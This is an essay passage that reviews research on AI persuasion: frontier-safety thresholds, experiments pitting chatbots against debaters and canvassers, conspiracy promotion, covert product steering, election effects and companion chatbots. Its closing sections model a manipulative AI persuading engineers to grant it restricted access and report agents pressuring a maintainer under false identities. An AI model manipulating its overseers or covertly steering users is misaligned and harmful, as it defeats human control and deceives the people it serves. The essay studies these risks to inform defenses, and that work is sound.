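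Some relevant abilities belong to the model, at least when the tester fixes the instructions and conditions. They include keeping up a false identity for months, noticing what a person is afraid of, and making a convincing case for either side of an argument. A definition for a training trigger would have to consist of such abilities. Defining the trigger this way also weakens the complaint that it would catch harmless chatbots, because testers would be right to worry about a chatbot if its success at honest fundraising showed that it could also run a devastating scam.

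That reply works only if skill at one kind of persuasion carries over to others. Persuading someone of a policy in 14 minutes is very different from sustaining an invented romance for three months, so a high score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. A credible definition would probably need separate tests for political persuasion, fraud and manipulation of a model's own supervisors.

A model's ability to make falsehoods convincing deserves a test of its own. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* warns about systems that are "super-persuasive but not super-truthful". If a chatbot can make a compelling case for almost anything, a compelling case from it is no longer a good reason to believe the conclusion. This affects true beliefs too, because people can't rely on the arguments that support them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about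 equally associated with persuasion, so the policy chatbot can persuade people with a mixture of both.

A developer could separately measure how well a model persuades people of claims known to be false and claims known to be true. This would be more informative than one overall score, because an honest persuader would have no need to convince people of falsehoods. It would not solve the whole problem, since many political claims have no agreed answer and people can manipulate each other with the truth.

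### Whether other thresholds are just as vague

Defenders of a persuasion trigger can reply that developers already act on other loosely worded thresholds. One threshold in OpenAI's 2023 framework was whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with a biological weapon, but the framework did not define how much improvement was meaningful. Google's current threshold for cyberattacks requires "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, which is no more exact than its threshold for manipulation.

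Vagueness alone would disqualify most thresholds. Critics complained about OpenAI's other categories from the start. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called the 2023 document "very vague" and thought that several parts needed more detail. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the concern that the high and critical thresholds were far too high in every category.

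The parallel is weaker for checking the result. OpenAI's critical grade for cyberattacks in 2023 required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects, without human help. That is an extreme standard, but a tester can give the model a program and see whether the attack works. Testers may disagree about how many programs are enough, but they don't need a theory of anyone's natural interest to recognise a break-in. For the medium grade, OpenAI gave saving more than half of an expert's time as an example of what would qualify.

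For biological weapons, testers usually can't observe the final harm either, so they rely on substitutes such as whether a model helps with a difficult laboratory step. But people agree that a working weapon would be bad, whereas they disagree about whether a successful political argument is. This disagreement is specific to persuasion, and more careful wording can't remove it. A definition can avoid much of it by focusing on fraud, false identities and known falsehoods, though it would then miss some one-sided political persuasion.

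Vagueness alone doesn't explain why OpenAI has left its manipulation tiers blank. Its 2026 governance framework sets three tiers for loss of control, even though OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. The highest requires a model to be "superior to the most expert humans" at most complex projects. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar comparison with experts for persuasion, and "most complex projects" is hardly easier to define than "arguments about public policy". OpenAI could write a provisional persuasion tier in the same way, then revise it as testing improved.

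## Whether AI already persuades better than people

In text conversations about public policy, recent AI models have changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But most of the change was gone when researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later.

### Contests with ordinary people

Until about mid-2025, much of the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Many early experiments had people read a single short message written by a person or a model. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports such comparisons on policies including an assault weapons ban. Both kinds of message shifted opinion slightly, and by similar amounts. The human writers were members of the public, so a political consultant might have done better.

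*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI more persuasive than people by 0.02 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread, were 25 points on a 100-point scale, AI's lead would be half a point. This average is weak evidence about newer models in conversation because the search for studies ended in May 2025, seven of the 12 comparisons used one-off messages, and five used models from the old GPT-3 family. The results also varied a great deal between studies.

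In conversation, a model can also persuade by answering the other person's objections. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran short debates in which 900 participants faced either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents demographic facts about the participant. GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive than human opponents 64 percent of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. The researchers later found a calculation error, and *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 with the facts was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them. The facts may still have helped, since the estimate favored GPT-4 with them, but the experiment was too small to show whether personal data makes a model more persuasive.

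People who volunteer for persuasion experiments often have little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid both sides. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. Human persuaders earned money for getting them to choose a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. Quiz takers chose the recommended answer 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 59.9 percent when the persuader was human.

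Claude's lead over human persuaders was largest when it argued for a wrong answer. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent of the questions right. Their accuracy fell to 62 percent when a human argued for a wrong answer and to 55 percent when Claude did, a drop roughly twice as large.

DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at misleading people. The researchers compared it with the human persuaders from the earlier experiment rather than recruiting new ones. Claude led human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question but lost about a point of that lead with each further question. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. They did not become similarly cautious with human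 persuaders. A test based on a single conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive an AI is, since people in ordinary life can sometimes check what it told them and remember that it was wrong.

### The contest with experts

Hackenburg and colleagues, most of whom work at Oxford University or the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested AI against people with proven skill at persuasion. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy proposals. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

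The researchers sought people who could out-persuade AI. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let the debaters vote on which proposals everyone would argue. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations each in their careers.

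| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a bonus for each conversation, 4 days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and bonus scheme, 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
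| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI moved persuadees about 13 points more than a neutral conversation did, so the debaters were roughly two-thirds as effective. The debaters' results were closer to those of people picked at random than to AI's. Despite their experience, the canvassers did no better than the debaters, perhaps because typing to a stranger uses few of the skills people learn by canvassing door to door. AI was ahead on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

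### Why AI won

Board-game players have improved by studying programs that can beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could do the same. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

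The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made about half as many checkable claims again. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. AI had led them by 6.0 points in the first experiment, and it led by 4.1 in the second. (The 4.6 points in the table compare the debaters with AI's results from all three experiments.)

Slowing the AI down made much more difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held some AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between them and the coached debaters was zero, and a true gap of more than about 1.7 points either way is unlikely. The slowed AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation, compared with 4.7 for the debaters, so it had more chances to make its case and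 was no more persuasive per message.

The set-up also held the human persuaders back a little. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster.

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed matters because it lets the AI make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slowed AI lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much it taught them, but their enjoyment of the conversation fell only about half as much as those ratings.

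It is unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little support, or people may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. A longer list is also more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person. If a chatbot gives a commuter 30 reasons to support a bus lane, he may change his mind because of the one about his daughter's asthma.

The claims may not be the cause, because nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer of them. Slowing the AI changed the number of claims, but also the length of its messages and the wait between them. The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the coached debaters did as well as an AI that made 12. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 percent, which implies that these debaters made only four or five. Either they chose their claims better or something besides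 claims helped them.

Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude did well in their quiz partly because it used more words of total certainty, such as "completely". But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders were more persuasive than the humans while using fewer of these words. The human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

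If speed is the main cause of AI's lead, AI doesn't need special insight into people to persuade better than they do. A company could then remove most of its chatbot's lead by limiting the length and pace of its replies, but a propagandist running their own copy of a model would have no reason to do so.

### True and false claims

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard many inaccurate claims felt they had learned about as much as people who heard accurate ones. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

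Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well AI can persuade people of things that are almost certainly false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version did about as well in both directions. The experiments included no human persuaders, so they can't show that AI is better than people at misleading others.

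Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made a large difference. It then raised belief in the theory by just 4.6 points but could still lower it by 11. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. In the rest, it could still mislead people by picking true facts that seemed to support a false conclusion.

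Newer models differed widely even without that instruction. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored requests to promote a conspiracy theory and lowered belief in it by 14 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. How much harm an AI does with false claims therefore depends on its training as well as its skill.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. When an AI corrected the false claims straight after the conversation with the unsafeguarded model, belief fell by 19 points, to below its level before that conversation. People were reluctant to repeat in public what the AI had told them. After an AI argued for a theory, the proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting it rose by at most 9 points, which could have been chance. That proportion fell by 24 points when an AI argued against a theory. The posts were mock-ups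 because the researchers didn't want to spread real conspiracy theories.

### Donations, petitions and purchases

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus the people being persuaded gave to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to focus on what a donation would achieve.

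People who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more than people who had a neutral conversation, while those who talked with Claude gave about 21p more. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. The threefold difference is only a rough estimate, since the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2p to 12p.

This is the best evidence that AI's advantage extends beyond opinions, but the sums were tiny. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from signing up to pay £10 a month. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces, and people could refuse without turning someone away in person.

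*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) is a separate study that had no human persuaders. The researchers asked people to sign real petitions from groups that campaign on issues such as child poverty, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. They counted only participants who finished entering their names and email addresses on a separate page. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

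The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment or the eight strategies in the second. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the AI mix all the techniques. But with only 15 and eight comparisons, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship, especially since all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing.

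The difference makes sense if AI changes the opinions of some people and the behavior of others. Opinions moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did. A woman who has always wanted electoral reform can hardly move any higher on an opinion scale, but she may never have got around to signing anything, and a seven-minute conversation may be enough to get her to sign.

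An AI that is better than a debater at changing opinions might therefore not be better than an organiser at getting supporters to act. AI did do better than people at getting small donations, but researchers would have to test petitions, votes and purchases separately.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether chatbots could steer shoppers. The researchers let 2,012 American readers choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. When a search page listed the sponsored books first, 22 percent of people chose one, barely more than chance. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 27 percent did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61 percent chose one.

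Warnings did little to protect people. Even 55 percent of those who saw a "Sponsored" label and were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some books chose a sponsored one. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its promotion, the share fell to 41 percent, but fewer than one person in ten could identify the books it had promoted. The chatbots often persuaded people by praising the other books so faintly that they seemed less appealing, and conversations in which they raised more doubts about those books were more likely to end in a sponsored choice.

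The study shows that a chatbot can steer a choice that people don't care much about. At the end, participants could swap their book for $1, and between 61 and 70 percent did, although every book in the catalogue cost at least $2.99. Salvi and colleagues point out that people whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, so it hadn't simply pushed them into something they disliked. But the experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human bookseller, and a good one might also get most customers to take the book she recommends.

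### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from all four experiments. About two-thirds of those from the first three answered the policy questions again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5.

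About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving. But the first donations had already gone to the charity, so the decay matters less when a persuader, such as a fraudster, wants something done at once.

The lasting effect on opinions is small, but it came from a single conversation of about 15 minutes. Its persistence also makes it less likely that people had simply told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Nobody knows whether a chatbot that returned to the subject every week would keep the effect at 13 points, increase it, or become less persuasive, as Claude began to do over ten quiz questions. This matters because fears about AI companions depend on long relationships, which none of these experiments tested.

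### Tasks and audiences

So far, AI has clearly beaten experts at changing opinions about policy and at raising small donations. Both results come from typed conversations with British volunteers who had never met the persuader. The evidence on petitions, purchases and conspiracy theories shows that AI can influence people in other ways, but not that it does so better than a skilled person.

AI's advantage held across most of that audience. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the people being persuaded into 49 overlapping groups by demographic, political and psychological traits, and AI was significantly ahead in 45 of them. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, partly because those who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement. It was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

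In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Political views, age and religion made no reliable difference. Frequent users may have learned to discount chatbots' claims, but they could also differ from other people in other ways.

Most of the research comes from English-speaking countries, though Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in Hebrew in which models were about as persuasive as people. People who would refuse to talk politics with a stranger may be harder to persuade than the paid volunteers in these studies.

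Whether AI would keep its lead in speech is an open question. A 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace, and most people would interrupt long before the end. AI might therefore lose much of the advantage it gets from speed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI could persuade people by voice, but that test had only 24 participants, let them read a transcript as they listened, and did not compare AI with human persuaders. People might gain more than AI from speaking aloud, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text.

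The stakes were also low. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, but the contest Hackenburg's team ran between AI and experts did not include a choice between candidates. None of these experiments tested whether AI could talk an official into revealing a secret or an engineer into ignoring a warning. Those people would have much more to lose than a volunteer with a £1 bonus, and they might already trust the colleague who was telling them not to do it.

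## Whether stronger persuasion would cause severe harm

Researchers running persuasion experiments pay participants for their attention, but a political campaign has to find its own audience, and its effects have to last until people vote. Sceptics think these obstacles will limit a very persuasive AI much as they have always limited very persuasive people. Their case is strong when the aim is to persuade millions of strangers, but weaker when people already trust the persuader or when only a few people need to be won over.

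### Small effects on voters

American presidential candidates already give skilled persuaders enormous budgets, with little effect on voters. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports tests of 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people during the campaign. Participants watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

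A small average could hide advertisements that work brilliantly on some people and backfire on others. Coppock and colleagues looked for this across 59 experiments and found little sign of it. Attacks did about as well as praise, and the effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans and in safe and contested states. (Their later *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects eight numbers but none of the conclusions.)

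Studies of real campaigns have also found little or no effect on voters. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews many of these studies and argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. For example, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The study was large enough to detect small changes in turnout, but the overall impact was minimal. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured Democratic vote share in the precincts where a set of online advertisements ran and found only a small effect.

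Simon and Altay attribute these results to voters' existing loyalties and beliefs. Party loyalty often forms early in life, and people trust their own beliefs over what others tell them. New information shifts their views a little, but often doesn't change their vote. A woman who learns from a fact-check that her candidate lied about crime figures may accept the correction and vote for him anyway.

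Chatbots have an advantage over advertisements because they can answer objections. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that, in a study by Lin and colleagues, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. That was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland. Older evidence on campaigns may therefore understate how much a chatbot can persuade someone who is already talking to it.

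### Getting people to listen

Most people will never start a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. Tappin (2025) points out in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that some online content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as the typical post, whereas hardly any message is tens of times as persuasive as an average one. Suppose an ordinary post changes the minds of 1 in 1,000 viewers. If 10,000 people see it, it persuades 10. A post twice as persuasive would persuade 20 with the same audience, but an ordinary post with a million viewers would persuade 1,000. On this view, a propagandist should care more about distribution than about having the best chatbot.

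In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of getting people's attention. They ran two experiments with more than 10,000 people. The first compared chatbots with films of human persuaders. A three-minute video of a teacher and a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

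They then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot. Advertising through Meta, Facebook's parent company, cost $3.68 per conversation, including computing. Offering people a $1 gift card lowered this to $2.64, and a paid survey platform cost $2.39. If each conversation gained 0.05 lasting votes, as the first experiment suggested, a vote would cost between $48 and $74. They estimated that a vote gained through video advertising costs $100.

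This makes chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends on assumptions that favor them. Chen and colleagues assumed that conversations would work as well on the public as they had in the experiment, while advertisements would work only 1 percent as well. The 1 percent figure came from the most pessimistic of the 12 experts they surveyed. The median expert expected 14 percent, which would lower the price of a vote from advertising to about $7.

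Chatbots were also hard to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw a gift card offer, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing the offer to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000 votes.

Results from newer models weaken one part of this argument. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven recent models shifted attitudes on two issues more than standard campaign advertisements did. But a chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it, so a campaign that doubled its chatbot's effect would gain very little if the chatbot still attracted fewer than one person in a hundred.

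### A 12.9-point effect across an electorate

Suppose that a campaign somehow gets 5 percent of an electorate to have one conversation each with an AI. Suppose also that these conversations work as well as those in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which moved people 12.9 points at once and left an effect of 1.9 points five to ten months later. The other 95 percent of voters don't change. The average attitude across the whole electorate then moves by:

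- 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.65 points immediately
- 0.05 × 1.9 ≈ 0.1 points some months later

Both figures are on a 100-point scale. Reaching 5 percent of voters is a generous assumption, because at Chen and colleagues' response rate, showing everyone the offer once would reach less than 1 percent. The 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters is a better guide to a choice between candidates. It implies an immediate average shift of about 0.2 points across all voters if 5 percent are reached. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift in that study remained weeks later, which would leave less than 0.1 points.

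The calculation leaves out repetition, close elections, targeting and opposing campaigns, and these don't all favour the persuader.

Repetition could make the effect larger or stop it from fading. Seeing 754 advertisements had little effect on voters, but a chatbot can continue an earlier argument instead of repeating the same message. Simon and Altay add that repeating a claim does less to make people believe it outside the laboratory, and that the effect disappears when they don't trust the source. These findings are more reassuring about anonymous propaganda than about a chatbot that someone has relied on for years.

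A tiny shift in votes can decide a close election. Alexander Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects as small as those his team had measured could do so. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. If Al Gore's campaign had held conversations with 5 percent of those voters, it would have needed to switch only about one vote in every 1,100 conversations. It could have held them in the last week, before their effect had time to fade. However, Kalla and Broockman concluded, in a passage that Coppock, Green and Porter quote, that "any persuasion near election day fails reliably", though they were writing about canvassers and advertisements rather than chatbots. A campaign also rarely knows in advance which state will be that close.

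Targeting can mean choosing whom to contact or tailoring what to say to them. Choosing whom to contact helps because a vote in a contested district is more likely to decide the result than one in a safe seat. Voters may also be easier to persuade in less prominent races, since The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that television advertising has larger effects in down-ballot contests. Tailoring seems to add less than people fear. Argyle et al. (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages persuaded people much more than a single generic message from an AI. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) found that training a model to persuade and giving it better instructions each had a larger effect than personalisation.

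Opposing campaigns can use chatbots too. If two parties each reached the same 5 percent of voters with equal skill, their effects would largely cancel out. They might not cancel completely, because the models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* were much more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. The study covered only two issues, so the difference could reflect the issues rather than the parties. Still, two campaigns with identical access to a model might get unequal help from it.

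If AI persuasion swung an election, voters could usually reverse the result at the next one, so the harm would be severe only if the winner started a war or stopped holding elections. Ordinary campaigns can also elect such a person, so the added danger from AI is the small extra chance that one wins.

### Influence operations so far

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt them. In the best-known incident, up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results. Simon and Altay consider politicians' willingness to lie a much bigger problem.

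That record shows the alarm was premature. It is weaker evidence about later elections, because the notorious incidents of 2024 involved fake voices and pictures rather than long arguments with voters. The lack of a visible effect also can't rule out shifts of a few tenths of a percentage point, which nobody could separate from everything else that happens in a campaign.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public. Their sources include a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a September 2026 report by Anthropic on the misuse of its models. The reports establish that people are using AI this way, but not how many people have changed their minds as a result.

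In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect AI to help such operations mainly by making them cheaper. A small government that could not afford a large propaganda office can now produce a lot of material and monitor what people write. The researchers still expect that most people will see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. More operations would therefore not necessarily persuade many more people, although constant monitoring could harm dissidents without changing anybody's mind.

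### Acting against one's own interest

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They criticised earlier tests in which persuadees had nothing to lose, such as when they only had to answer a survey question differently. They also criticised tests in which persuadees gave up a small bonus to charity, since people often give to charity willingly.

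Two later experiments come close to testing the prediction. In the first, Claude raised about three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did. The canvassers were trained, but a gift of pennies to a children's charity is the kind of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected. In the second, the quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude misled people more often than human persuaders did, and people who followed it to a wrong answer lost money. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants with a financial incentive. The quiz takers also believed the advice was good, so they did not knowingly choose to lose money.

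The prediction therefore hasn't been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it properly. It may also matter less than it seems to, because a persuader who can deceive people doesn't have to overcome their self-interest. Human fraudsters regularly convince victims that they are helping a fiancée or making an investment. An AI that was only as good as these fraudsters would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and could still do great harm by reaching many people.

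AI has already been used in large frauds. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after fraudsters used AI-generated likenesses of senior colleagues. The fraud relied on convincing imitation rather than persuasive argument, so it is weak evidence about how dangerous better persuaders would be. A better persuader would mostly help with frauds that depend on long correspondence.

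A fraud victim's loss is often permanent. A pensioner who has given away her savings, for example, can't earn them again. Across a society, the damage accumulates case by case, so banks and police can respond to early cases before later ones happen. Fraud would have to grow enormously, or target something like a payment system, to resemble the disasters that developers wrote their frameworks for.

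### Control over the systems people consult

Simon and Altay acknowledge that mass persuasion sometimes works very well. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people quickly believed the news because they trusted journalists on such matters and all the journalists agreed. People accept surprising claims about how continents formed for much the same reason, and in both cases trust matters more than rhetorical skill.

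Chatbots may be acquiring that kind of trust, and they already have an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) describes millions of people using them to find and create information about elections. Users come to a popular chatbot on their own, so the company that runs it doesn't have to pay $2 to start a conversation.

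If 60 percent of an electorate regularly consulted the same assistant, and a slight slant in its answers moved each user by only 1 point, the average attitude would shift by 0.6 points. That is almost as much as the immediate effect of the campaign that reached 5 percent of voters with a far more persuasive AI. The assistant could cause this shift without arguing for either party, for example by describing both parties' tax plans accurately but always finishing with what the opposition's plan would cost. If the slant continued, the effect might not fade as it does after one conversation.

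Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers would still decide which positions their models would argue for. A supplier could refuse to help one side of a debate about regulating AI, and campaigners on that side would have to use worse tools. Nyhan and colleagues worry more about states. A government that controls AI development in its country could build its preferred account of history and politics into the models, and it would not need to persuade people who had grown up with no other source.

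Stronger AI persuasion could also do good by giving a village campaign cheap, skilled advocacy against a property developer that employs lobbyists. Whether chatbots leave people better or worse informed depends partly on what they replace. Someone who switches from a dishonest television channel to a mostly accurate chatbot is probably better informed, even if the chatbot is slightly biased.

Of the routes to mass influence, slanting the answers of popular chatbots could do the most damage, because many people already use and trust them. The slant is fairly easy to reverse in an open society, where journalists can put the same questions to several chatbots and publish the differences, and users can switch to a competitor. Where one government controls every chatbot and newspaper, almost nobody can expose the slant or offer an alternative.

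The sceptics' argument about exposure supports this concern but counts against a trigger based on persuasive skill. A model with average ability could sway an electorate if enough people consulted it. A persuasion test would pass that model but might fail a highly persuasive one that hardly anyone used.

### Long relationships with chatbots

Single conversations are also a poor guide to how a companion chatbot might influence someone over several years. Chen and colleagues doubted that chatbots were yet a major threat to democracy, but thought they would very likely become more persuasive as users grew to trust them and feel attached to them. They also thought it would be expensive to keep people in such long relationships. This is true for a political campaign, which has to recruit everyone it wants to talk to, but a companion company's users may pay for the conversations themselves.

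So far, the reported harms from these relationships have been personal rather than political. Several American families have sued Character.AI or OpenAI over the suicides of relatives, including teenagers, who had confided in chatbots. They allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths. The allegations alone do not prove this, and it is hard to know what a person in distress would have done without the chatbot. The families do not need to show that anyone intended the chatbot to persuade their relative of anything. A model that simply agrees with a vulnerable person may reinforce an idea that a friend would have challenged.

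These harms can be as severe as any for the people involved, including death. They can also add up, because a fault in a popular model may affect many vulnerable users at once. Once someone recognises the harm, the company can limit how long it continues by changing the model for all users within a day. But recognition may take time, because the conversations are private and the affected user may be the person least likely to complain.

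Political influence through companions is more speculative. A company or government that wanted to exploit millions of users' attachment to their companions would have the reach that campaigns lack and an audience unusually willing to listen. Users might resent the interference and leave, or they might not notice it.

### A few people with authority

The population calculation has little bearing on a persuader who needs only one official to sign an order. Scarce attention is also less of an obstacle, because officials read messages as part of their jobs, and an engineer who supervises an AI system has to read what it writes. The persuasion doesn't need to last for months if the decision takes effect the same day.

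A model with a small chance of persuading each person can have a much larger chance of persuading at least one. Suppose that 20 engineers can each grant a model access to a restricted system, and that a manipulative model has a 2 percent chance of persuading each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one engineer grants access is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, even though an experiment would show the model failing to persuade 98 percent of people.

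Institutions can greatly reduce these odds. If two particular engineers must both approve the request, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. The real protection would be weaker, because the second engineer may sign whatever the first has signed, and the model may be talking to both of them. But banks and armed forces have long used rules like this against human persuaders, and requiring the second person to check the evidence independently would strengthen the protection.

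Some evidence suggests that AI agents will pressure people in positions of trust. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program that many other people may rely on, so this is a modest version of the danger. However, such an attempt is evidence that agents are inclined to pressure people, not that they are skilled at it.

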